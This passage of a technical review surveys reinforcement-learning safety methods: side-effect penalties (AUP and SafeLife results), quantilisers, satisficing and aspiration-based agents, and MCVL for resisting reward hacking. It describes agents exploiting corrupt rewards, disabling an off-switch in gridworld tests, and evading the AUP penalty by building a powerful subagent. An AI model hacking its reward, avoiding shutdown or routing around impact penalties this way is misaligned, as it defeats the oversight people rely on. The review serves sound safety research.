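Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. In each, the agent earned 1 for completing its task and lost 2 on a hidden score if it caused a particular side effect. They used 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, so none contained information about which side effects were bad.

| Method | Crate stuck in corner | Person hit | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Pallet blocked |
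|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In these tests, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used AUP's baseline and counted the same changes as AUP.

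In the crate test, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate. This suggests that an action which spoils one goal tends to spoil many others. If the values of different goals were unrelated, the agent would need a vast number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't trap the crate". But these worlds had only dozens of states, and trapping the crate makes a large share of them unreachable, so it would affect almost any random goal.

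Full AUP used a perfect model of the environment to look nine steps ahead. The model-free version compared each action with a single step of inaction, which is why it failed the off-switch test. In that test, the episode ended early unless the agent disabled the switch within two steps. If the agent did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so the comparison made disabling it immediately look almost harmless. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is running, the difference was 1, but the true effect with γ = 0.996 was 250. A one-step comparison will underestimate any harm that the agent could do just as easily a step later.

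Raising λ above 1 stopped the model-free agent from disabling the switch, but it also stopped the agent from finishing its tasks. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty exactly λ. The net reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much harder test, with levels that have billions of possible states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. The agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and small disturbances can spread. The task reward ignores patterns of green cells, but damage to them counts as a side effect. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

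In a world this large, an agent can't learn action values for rewards that assign a random number to every state. Turner and colleagues instead used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each view of the game and then reconstruct it. They made it compress each view into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. Training had three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random to collect views for training the autoencoder.
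2. For the next million steps, it learned action values for the auxiliary reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, PPO trained a new policy on the task reward minus the penalty. The auxiliary values stayed fixed while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The penalty in this study was an average over the auxiliary goals and had no scale term, so its values of λ aren't comparable with those from the gridworlds. The next table compares AUP with ordinary PPO on the four tasks.

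| Task | Source of reward | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Creating grey cells in marked areas | Higher | 27.8% of PPO's |
| append-spawn | The same, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |
| append-still | The same, with more green cells and no yellow ones | Lower | 63% of PPO's |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | Similar | About 75% of PPO's |

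The best result came from the only task on which Turner and colleagues had tuned the settings. They also evaluated each policy on the same eight levels it had trained on. On append-still, AUP earned less reward than PPO and had longer episodes, averaging about 780 steps compared with 472.

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value led to fewer side effects than AUP in append-still and prune-still-easy. Little changes by itself in those tasks, so the agent causes nearly every difference from the start. But agents trained with this penalty consistently earned less reward than AUP agents, and they usually earned none in append-spawn, where cells keep changing. The cruder penalty also penalised the agent in full for moving a crate, whereas AUP penalised it only a little because the agent could move the crate back.

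Replacing the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels cut side effects by 48% on append-spawn but did little on the other tasks. A single arbitrary goal can therefore be enough to reduce side effects, but how well it works depends on the form of the goal.

AUP took 8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for PPO. Once the penalty began, AUP learned append-still-easy faster than PPO had. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent toward the task as well as away from side effects. If so, AUP may earn less reward on tasks where the penalty doesn't help in this way.

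### Stronger penalties and more goals

Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on append-still-easy. In these runs, the agent with default settings earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, a smaller reduction in side effects than in the main comparison. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

The agent can always avoid the penalty by doing nothing, so λ has to rise slowly. A weak penalty early in training lets the agent learn the task first, and later increases push it toward less damaging ways of earning the same reward. If the penalty becomes too strong before the agent has found a less damaging way, doing nothing scores higher than doing the task.

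Side effects increased with the number of training levels, but AUP's worst setting still beat PPO for every number tested, including when every episode used a new level. In that case, an autoencoder that produced 16 numbers instead of one greatly reduced side effects without lowering the reward.

Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, four or eight goals did worse than one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no explanation for it. However, the autoencoder still produced a single number in this test, so according to the published description, every added goal rewarded that same number, at most multiplied by a constant. The test therefore varied how many estimates of one goal the agent learned, and did not test whether a more varied set of goals would help.

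### When doing nothing is a bad reference

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but leads to a crash for a car on a motorway. A dangerous baseline also lets other harms go unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to design such a default for each kind of task, and some environments have no do-nothing action.

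The stepwise baseline also removes the agent's incentive to undo its side effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that leaves the house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. AUP penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated future assumes that it will then do nothing. Closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty. The older inaction baseline would encourage the agent to close the door, but it would also encourage it to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to separate the effects of completing the task, which the agent should not undo, from other effects, which it may undo. That works for tasks with a clear end point, but they had no solution for tasks that earn reward continuously.

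The same assumption distorts the assessment of actions that only make sense as part of a sequence. When an agent considers jumping, the simulation contains the jump but no attempt to land. Letting the simulated agent follow its current policy would be more realistic.

### Harmless changes and other people's losses

Not every change matters. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. A small amount of poison would be penalised less than a larger amount of oxygen, and changing the penalty's strength wouldn't fix that. AUP allows designers to choose auxiliary goals that poison would make harder to achieve and oxygen wouldn't, but they would then have to specify what they value, which AUP was meant to spare them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers a principle for choosing these goals by treating the problem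 as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only later. Until then, its best strategy is to stay able to perform well on average over the objectives it might be given. Under this account, useful auxiliary goals are those that people might plausibly want.

Chaotic environments make the problem worse. If every movement eventually alters the weather, every action differs greatly from inaction, and an agent that predicts consequences more accurately will find more reasons to do nothing. SafeLife provides some evidence against this worry, because its patterns are chaotic and the agent still worked at moderate penalties. But the agent compressed each view into one number, which would hide most small differences. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two exact futures.

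*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the different objection that AUP protects the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. If an agent deletes a stranger's only copy of a photograph, and no auxiliary goal depends on that photograph, the penalty is zero. The gridworld agent did avoid hitting a person, because the person's presence affected how well it could achieve its random goals. AUP therefore protects people only as far as harming them changes what the agent could achieve. The 2026 proposal instead begins with a limit on harm to others and lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit.

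### Evading the penalty

The most serious objection concerns agents that can build other agents. According to the forum post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, an agent can often create a subagent without triggering the penalty. The subagent can then become very powerful and pursue the original goal, also without triggering the penalty.

This is possible because the penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the subagent pursues the task and also restrains the agent, so that the agent's auxiliary values stay what they would have been if it had done nothing. Every difference in the formula is then zero, whatever the subagent does to the rest of the world. Using the task reward as the auxiliary goal would block some simpler tricks, because the agent couldn't become better at its task without changing the auxiliary value. It wouldn't block this one, because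 the subagent could do the work while the agent's own ability to do the task stayed low.

The gridworld and SafeLife agents could not build anything of the kind, so those experiments did not test this risk. The risk matters more for software agents, which can start other programs. Turner concedes that the thesis contains no method that reliably stops an agent from seeking power, and presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact.

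AUP also doesn't prevent damage while the agent is learning. In SafeLife, the agent had no penalty for the first 1.1 million steps and acted entirely at random for 100,000 of them. A robot trained this way in a real factory could break the equipment before learning to protect it. Turner and colleagues say AUP should be compatible with safe-exploration methods, which limit mistakes during training. If an accurate simulator exists, training in it would avoid the problem.

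### Language-model agents

Side effects are a practical problem for current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the requested goal, and a reward for completing the task would have missed the changes in those runs. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language-model agents has mostly dealt with side effects when evaluating models, not when training them.

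A direct penalty can help when designers know which harm to look for. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. Penalising those favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in situations designed to tempt the agents, but the share of favours they granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty required designers to specify the harm in advance, a requirement AUP is designed to avoid.

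*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula to language models. It replaces the auxiliary action values with scores from several smaller models, and penalises each action for the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The method also adjusts the penalty strength during use to keep the rate of violations near a chosen target.

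The first experiment compared fixed and adjustable penalty strengths in a gridworld where an agent had to avoid harming wildlife that was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions used true auxiliary action values, as in the original AUP. At nearly equal violation rates, the adjustable version earned a reward of 70 (22.9% violations) and the fixed version earned 62 (22.5%). In one winter comparison, the fixed version waited up to 33 steps at a time and visited 19 cells, while the adjustable version visited 36 but did more harm.

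They then tested language-model agents in two text adventure games. Five smaller models scored each possible action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
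| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

In the first game, the looser target removed about two-fifths of the violations without measurably reducing the reward. In the second, it removed more but reduced the reward by about a fifth. These scores rate how ethical an action is and don't estimate what the agent could achieve after taking it. The default was also whichever action another model rated as involving the fewest violations. The experiment therefore supports AUP's way of combining several signals into one penalty, but not the idea that arbitrary goals can replace a description of harm.

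Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP mathematically to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. The penalty compares the auxiliary utilities the agent expects before and after an action, given its beliefs. Avoiding the penalty takes priority over the task reward, but not over accepting shutdown, preserving access to the off-switch or telling the truth. The basic one-step version compares each action with an imagined "do nothing" that leaves the world exactly as it is, so the agent never has to actually do nothing when that would be dangerous. But a moving car can't stay exactly where it is, so even careful driving could count as a change. Nayebi notes that problems remain for agents that work for hours with many tools, and for tasks with continuous or open-ended actions.

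## Aiming for a target value instead of the highest value

AUP changes the reward, and CQL and BSPO change the value estimates, but all three still search for the highest-scoring policy. Another approach keeps the estimates and changes how the agent uses them. A satisficer accepts any action whose estimated value reaches a threshold. A quantiliser samples from the top-rated fraction of a base policy's actions. An aspiration-based agent aims for a particular expected return and treats exceeding it as a failure.

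### Accepting anything above a threshold

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s for searching until an option is good enough. In the four-action example, a satisficer with a threshold of 2 accepts B, C and D, but the definition doesn't determine which one it takes. If it draws actions from the base policy until one is acceptable, it takes D 2% of the time and gets an average true value of 2.24. If it starts with the action that has the highest estimate, it takes D every time and gets −5.

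A capable satisficer might also build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of its work, calls this an obvious objection to satisficing.

A threshold that no action can reach causes a different problem. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a rule for repeated choices among actions with unknown average rewards. The rule scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average reward minus the threshold. If every average is below the threshold, every score is negative and the least-tried actions tend to score highest, so the agent keeps switching between actions. In simulations, adjusting the threshold to the evidence reduced the resulting loss. But if a loophole really gave a reward of 10, an agent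 that adjusted its threshold this way might learn to expect 10.

### Sampling from the top share of a base policy

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as a more precise form of satisficing. It ranks actions by estimated value and samples from the top share q of the base policy's probability. With q = 0.2, that share consists of D's 1% and C's 19%, so the quantiliser takes D 5% of the time and C 95%, which gives it a true value of 2.6.

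Quantilising multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. For any hidden harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ expected harm under the base policy / q

In the example, the hidden harm is D's overestimate of 15, which averages 0.15 under the base policy.

| Share q | Probability of D | Estimated value | Limit on harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
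| 100% (the base policy) | 0.01 | 1.77 | 0.15 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 2.54 | 0.30 | 2.24 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 3.35 | 0.75 | 2.60 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 4.40 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 15.00 | −5.00 |

D has the highest estimate, so the harm equals its limit in every row. A designer who knew the base policy's average harm, but not which action caused it, could subtract the limit from the estimated value in each row, and would then choose 20%. The forum post *when to use quantilization* describes the same trade-off in general. Quantilising works best when some fairly common actions do much better than average, as C does here. Without such actions, copying the base policy is better.

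Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee when the designer knows only the base policy's expected harm. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, that action might account for all the harm. Among rules within this limit, the quantiliser has the highest estimated value. The KL penalty is a softer limit because it can still make one action far more likely than it is under the base policy.

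The same limit bounds the risk that the agent builds a maximiser. If the base policy would do this in one of every million decisions, a 20% quantiliser would do it in at most five.

### When the harm bound fails

The bound holds only if hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose A also has a hidden benefit of 0.3. The base policy takes A half the time, so the benefit averages 0.15 and cancels D's harm, making the base policy's average hidden loss zero. A 20% quantiliser never takes A, so it still loses an average of 0.75 from D. As *when to use quantilization* explains, if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base policy gives any guarantee.

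MIRI notes that quantilisers also do badly in repeated games, partly because the increases in probability multiply across steps. If quantilising makes each step of a ten-step harmful plan five times as likely, the whole plan becomes almost ten million times as likely. Quantilising over whole plans would keep the factor at five, but the agent would then have to rank them.

In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a researcher who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantiliser an open problem. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling N actions from the base policy and taking the best, an approximation that needs no training. No action becomes more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so the best of five samples has the same harm bound as a 20% quantiliser. In the four-action example, the best of five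 has a true value of 2.25. But with 100 samples, the method picks D 63% of the time and its true value falls to about −2.1.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same weakness in models that control robots from images and instructions. As the number of candidates grew, the selected one was more likely to have an over-optimistic score. One remedy was to spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates. With 75 candidates, some settings raised the rate of safe task completion about 8 to 9 percentage points above the unsteered policy's 43.8%. Spreading the choice very widely lost most of that gain.

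### A test with one corrupt reward

Random choice helps only if good options outnumber bad ones among those with high scores. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) tested this in a small gridworld in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and its empty tiles were worth 0.1. The quantilising agent explored the grid, chose at random among the tiles whose observed reward reached a threshold, and stayed on the chosen tile. Unlike Taylor's rule, this agent uses a threshold and gives every qualifying tile equal weight instead of following a base policy.

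| Agent | True reward, 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With four goals, an even choice among the five high-reward tiles would average 0.72, close to the results. An agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there, so individual runs could differ widely from the average. The standard deviation across runs was 0.32 to 0.39 with four goals. With one goal, an even choice would average 0.45, and the agent scored below that at both thresholds.

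Softmax Q-learning also chooses at random, but among actions instead of states. If many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, choosing randomly among actions mostly leads to the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues show that a quantiliser choosing between the two states would pick the good one half the time.

They also prove that the quantiliser loses at most about 0.06 reward per step on average, compared with a fully informed agent, if high rewards are plentiful, the agent can stay in any state, and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. Most tasks don't let an agent earn reward by staying in one place. For those tasks, they define a version that samples among policies drawing reward from different states, but it has to estimate the value of every policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

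### Aiming for an exact return

An aspiration-based agent tries to make its expected return equal to a target, written ℵ (aleph). If no action has exactly that value, the agent mixes the nearest action above the target with the nearest below it, and takes the upper one with probability

p = (ℵ − Q(lower)) / (Q(upper) − Q(lower))

In the four-action example, an agent with a target of 2.5 chooses B and C with equal probability and gets a true value of 2.5. With a target of 5, it chooses C with probability 5/7 and D with probability 2/7. The estimated value is then 5, but the true value is about 0.71. A target therefore protects the agent only if the agent can reach it without the exploit, which here means a target no higher than C's value of 3.

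The choice of actions to mix also matters. A mix that takes A five times in six and D once in six would also have an average estimated value of 2.5, but its true average value is 0.

### From a fraction to a target return

Aspiration-based Q-learning is an attempt to learn such a policy by trial and error. Its simplest version sets a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and aims in every state for the value that lies that far between the lowest and highest estimates:

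ℵ = min Q(s, a) + λ · ( max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) )

The training target changes to match. Where Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state, this version uses

r + γ · [ min Q(s′, a′) + λ · ( max Q(s′, a′) − min Q(s′, a′) ) ]

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary Q-learning, and λ = 0 seeks the lowest return. The estimates provably converge for any λ.

However, λ alone doesn't determine the average return. Suppose an agent can stop with nothing or continue to a choice between 0 and 20. At λ = 0.5, it continues half the time and then gets 20 half the time, so it averages 5 instead of 10. In general, it averages 20λ². An inflated estimate can also raise the target, because the target depends on the highest estimated value. In the four-action example, λ = 0.5 gives a target of 5.5, which the policy has to meet by mixing C and D.

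The developers therefore let the designer set the return itself and passed the target from step to step. Two conditions have to hold. Consistency means that the target equals the expected reward plus the discounted target for the next state:

ℵₜ = E[ r + γ · ℵₜ₊₁ ]

Feasibility means that the new target lies between the lowest and highest values available in the next state. The obvious rule, called a hard update, subtracts the reward already received:

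ℵₜ₊₁ = (ℵₜ − r) / γ

Subtracting each reward from the target can leave the agent with a target it can't reach. Suppose it aims for a total of 10, without discounting, and its first action gives a reward of either 15 or 1 with equal probability. If it gets 15, the remaining target is -5, but the episode ends there. If it gets 1, it aims for the remaining 9 and gets it. Its total averages 12.5 because it doesn't aim lower after the unlucky outcome to offset the lucky one.

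Aspiration rescaling solves this by keeping the target at the same relative position within the range of possible returns. For each action, the agent also learns the expected return if it maximises at the next step and the expected return if it minimises there. Suppose the agent can choose between 0 and 9 after the payment of 1. The two values are then 12.5 and 8, and the target of 10 lies 4/9 of the way from 8 to 12.5. In the unlucky case, the agent therefore aims 4/9 of the way from 0 to 9, which is 4, for a total of 5 including the payment. The lucky case returns 15, so the average is the target of 10.

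### Success in bandits and failure in gridworlds

The developers tested these methods on repeated bandits, in which the agent chooses among actions with noisy rewards that don't affect later choices, and on two gridworlds. In the bandits, the return rose linearly with λ, as the theory predicts. The relationship looked quadratic in both gridworlds, one a boat race and the other an empty room with an exit. In the empty room, it was also noisy, and the return dropped at λ = 1, where ordinary deep Q-learning was itself unstable.

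Rescaling did worse than the hard update even though, in theory, only rescaling guarantees the right average. Early in training, the value estimates were too low, so the agent chose the highest-reward actions to try to reach its target. It overshot, then learned to avoid reward late in each episode to bring the total back down. In the bandits, this eventually brought the average close to the target.

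A later version trained separate upper and lower value estimates and kept the target between them. After 100,000 steps, both policies had settled, but their values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling matched the hard update in the bandits and the boat race, but the method still did poorly in the empty room. The developers suspected that the lower policy learned mostly about one corner and the upper one about the route to the exit, so neither had reliable values for the other's states.

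Their explanation is that hitting a target requires accurate values, while maximising only requires ranking the best action first. The hard update tolerates inaccurate values better than rescaling does, because it can correct an overshoot as long as the agent can refuse further reward.

If every estimate in the four-action example were 2 lower, the ranking would be the same, so a maximiser or quantiliser would act as before. But an agent aiming for 2.5 would estimate C at 1 and D at 8, so it would take D 21% of the time, and the true value of its policy would fall from 2.5 to 1.29. Deliberately low estimates like CQL's can therefore push an aspiration-based agent toward the action they are meant to discourage, unless they lower that action's estimate below the others.

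### Planning with a known model

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) avoids the learning problem by giving the agent an exact model of its environment. The environment must be finite and must never let the agent return to a state it has left. The goal can be a range instead of a single number, and can cover several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each.

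When the target concerns a single quantity, the planner first computes the lowest and highest expected totals from every state and action. It then picks a candidate action by any rule the designer chooses. If that action's range doesn't fit the target, the planner chooses randomly between the candidate and another action that shifts the average the other way, giving the candidate as high a probability as possible. When the next state is known, the planner moves the target range to the corresponding position within that state's range of expected totals and shrinks it if necessary. Dima and colleagues prove that if the original target range was achievable, the expected total always falls within it.

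Many policies meet the guarantee, so a designer can prefer actions that give less variable totals, resemble a default policy, or avoid states from which the agent could make the environment very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues recommend combining such criteria into a random choice that favours safer actions, because strictly optimising a safety criterion could bring back the problems of maximisation. In the four-action example, the agent could still freely choose D and balance it with A or B. The agent's safety therefore depends largely on these criteria. The numerical experiments measured how quickly the planner finds the policies that bound the achievable totals, so they give no evidence on whether the criteria work.

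### Hitting the target in every episode

An agent that mixes C and D to average 5 gets an observed return of 3 or 10 in each episode, so every episode misses the target. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, instead minimise the expected distance between the target and each episode's return. In the four-action example, this rule chooses C for a target of 5, because 3 is closer to 5 than 10 is. It switches to D only when the target is above 6.5, so it works better than mixing when the target is moderately too high, because mixing would already choose D some of the time.

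The DηN agent receives a running total, called the stock, as an extra input. The stock starts at minus the target and changes with each reward. It follows the same formula as the hard update, but with the opposite sign. DηN predicts the whole distribution of future returns and takes the action expected to finish closest to the target. The remaining target does not have to be feasible.

One trained network could aim for many targets. In a gridworld where the agent could combine rewards of 2 and −1, it aimed for returns from −8 to 7 and missed by at most 0.15 on average. In the video game Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues tested targets from −4 to 4:

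| Target | Average return | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

They blame the failure at a target of 4 on a shortage of examples with returns that high. The Pong results also depended on relabelling recorded play with different targets. They depended on short episodes of 25 seconds too, because discounting makes later points count for little. An agent can therefore learn to hit a target in a game much more complex than the earlier gridworlds. However, none of these tests included a misleading reward, so they don't show that controlling the observed return makes an agent safer.

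### Satisficing only at the start of training

Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, uses satisficing to stabilise early training. Four small networks learn action values from a target with a ceiling on the next state's value:

r + γ · min( max Q(s′, a′), B(s′) + m )

Here B is a running estimate of the returns the agent has achieved, and m is a margin. A larger network then copies the average of the four and continues training with van Hasselt and colleagues' Double DQN. That last phase maximises again, so the finished agent isn't a satisficer. If the reward for D really were 10, this procedure wouldn't stop the agent from choosing it.

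The results are mixed even as evidence of stability. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, Sat-EnQ averaged 354 and Double DQN 287. None of Sat-EnQ's ten runs failed (scored below half the optimum), compared with 40% of Double DQN's. Without the ceiling, Sat-EnQ's failure rate rose to 50%. In an 8-by-8 gridworld with slippery moves, Sat-EnQ succeeded 85% of the time and ordinary deep Q-learning 5%, a very weak baseline for such a small task. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum and reward is rare, Sat-EnQ got the lowest possible score in every run, while ordinary deep Q-learning succeeded 95% of the time. Çiftçi attributes Sat-EnQ's failure there to cautious updates that discourage the exploration needed to find rare rewards.

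The paper's mathematics also contains errors. A term in the training loss meant to discourage values above the ceiling penalises values below it instead. The stated upper bound on the training target leaves out the immediate reward. The proof that the ceiling can't increase variance assumes a fixed cap on the whole target, but the algorithm caps only the next state's value, at a level that differs between states. Sat-EnQ is therefore weak evidence that a temporary ceiling can steady training on small tasks with frequent rewards, and no evidence that it prevents reward hacking.

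## Rejecting training data that the current value estimate scores badly

Quantilisers and aspiration-based agents limit how they act on their value estimates, but they still learn from every reward they receive, including faulty ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces MCVL, a method that controls what the agent learns from. It applies to agents that train on a replay buffer, which stores records of their past steps. Before adding a surprising record, the agent forecasts how learning from it would change its policy. It scores the changed policy with its existing value estimates and discards the record if the score falls. Unlike a penalty for departing from a base policy, this rule doesn't limit how far the policy can move.

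### Two forecasts and one scoring rule

The agent learns a reward model R̂(s, a), which predicts the immediate reward, and action values Q̂(s, a). Together they estimate the return from a trial run, or rollout, of n steps:

Ĝ = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ̂(sₙ, aₙ)

The reward model covers the first n steps and the action value stands in for everything after them. A policy's score, Ĵ, is the average of Ĝ over k rollouts. The algorithm repeats five steps:

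1. The agent acts and receives a new record. If the reward is within a threshold δ of the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the record and skips to step 5.
2. Otherwise, it copies its networks twice and trains each copy for l updates. One copy uses the existing buffer, and the other uses the buffer plus the new record, which appears in every batch.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with R̂ and Q̂, frozen at their current values.
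4. It keeps the record if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the policy trained without it. If not, it discards the record and restarts the episode.
5. It carries out one ordinary training step on the buffer, which also updates R̂.

The scoring has to use the frozen estimates because the copy trained on the new record may already assign a high value to an exploit. The forecasts also have to span many updates. Opryshko and colleagues tried comparing the policy before and after each update, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. One update barely changes the policy, and by the time the policy does change, the critic and the reward model have both learned to assign a high value to the new behaviour.

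### The cell that pays 5

Opryshko and colleagues built a small gridworld called Box Moving to illustrate these decisions. The agent moves up and down a corridor, and when it steps on an arrow, a box moves in the arrow's direction. The goal is to move the box up, and the box returns to the centre each time it reaches the top. The agent first trains in a safe version. The full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives a spurious reward of +5. The agent can collect this reward repeatedly, but only by stepping on down-arrows, which move the box away from the goal.

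Suppose each step of the intended policy earns 1, and each step of the exploit earns −1 plus a bonus of 5, for a net reward of 4. An ordinary learner would settle on the exploit. When an MCVL agent first receives the bonus, the reward is far from what its reward model predicted, so the agent runs a check. After 500 updates, the copy trained with the new record pursues the bonus, while the copy trained without it keeps moving the box up. The frozen reward model does not predict the bonus. Over a 30-step rollout with γ = 0.95, it scores the intended policy at 15.7 and the exploit at −15.7, leaving aside the final action values. The agent therefore discards the record, and the bonus never affects its estimates.

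### Where the margin comes from

Let J\*(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward, and let π₊ and π₀ be the policies forecast with and without the new record. Suppose that Ĵ is never further than ε from J\* for either policy. Opryshko and colleagues prove three statements:

- Safety: if J\*(π₊) < J\*(π₀) − 2ε, the agent rejects the record.
- Permissiveness: if the agent rejects the record, then J\*(π₊) < J\*(π₀) + 2ε.
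- Bounded degradation: if the agent accepts the record, then J\*(π₊) ≥ J\*(π₀) − 2ε.

The margin is 2ε because the agent compares two scores, and they can each be wrong by up to ε in opposite directions. Suppose ε = 2 and π₀ is worth 10. If π₊ is worth 7, the scores could be 8 for π₀ and 9 for π₊, and the agent would accept a record that lowers its value by 3. If π₊ is worth 5, its score is at most 7, which is below the lowest possible score for π₀, so the agent rejects the record. Bounded degradation follows from the safety statement, because if the agent rejects every record that would lower its value by more than 2ε, any record it accepts lowers its value by at most 2ε.

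With exact dynamics and unlimited rollouts, the error has a bound of its own:

ε ≤ ε_R · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · ε_Q

Here ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the action values, measured against the true reward. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the bound is 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q, so a reward-model error of 0.1 adds 3.1 to the guaranteed margin. Longer rollouts tighten the bound when ε_Q is more than 20 times ε_R. Opryshko and colleagues expect the action values to be less accurate than the reward model, because the action values were not trained on the forecast policies.

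The guarantee therefore depends on ε, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. A single loophole can make the guarantee useless, because ε_R is the largest error over all states and actions. If the reward model had already learned to overvalue the faulty cell by 5, the margin would be 157, which is more than the largest possible difference between discounted returns in the illustration, 40.

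Opryshko and colleagues expect the errors to do less damage in practice, because both policies are evaluated with the same frozen estimates and much of the error cancels. But the errors cancel best when the two policies visit similar states, and an exploit usually leads to different ones. The proposition also covers one decision at a time, so it does not limit the total loss from accepting many slightly harmful records.

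### Seven tasks

The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots:

| Task | Loophole | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays +5 for moving the box down | Moving the box up |
| Absent Supervisor | A penalty cell on the shortest route goes unpunished when no supervisor is present | Reaching the goal, with the penalty always counted |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | Number of tomatoes actually watered |
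| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | Collecting diamonds and not rocks |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays +50 | Reaching the target with little effort |
| Ant | Hitting the ground hard while running fast pays a bonus | The usual reward for running, without the bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front tip low pays a bonus | The usual reward for running, without the bonus |

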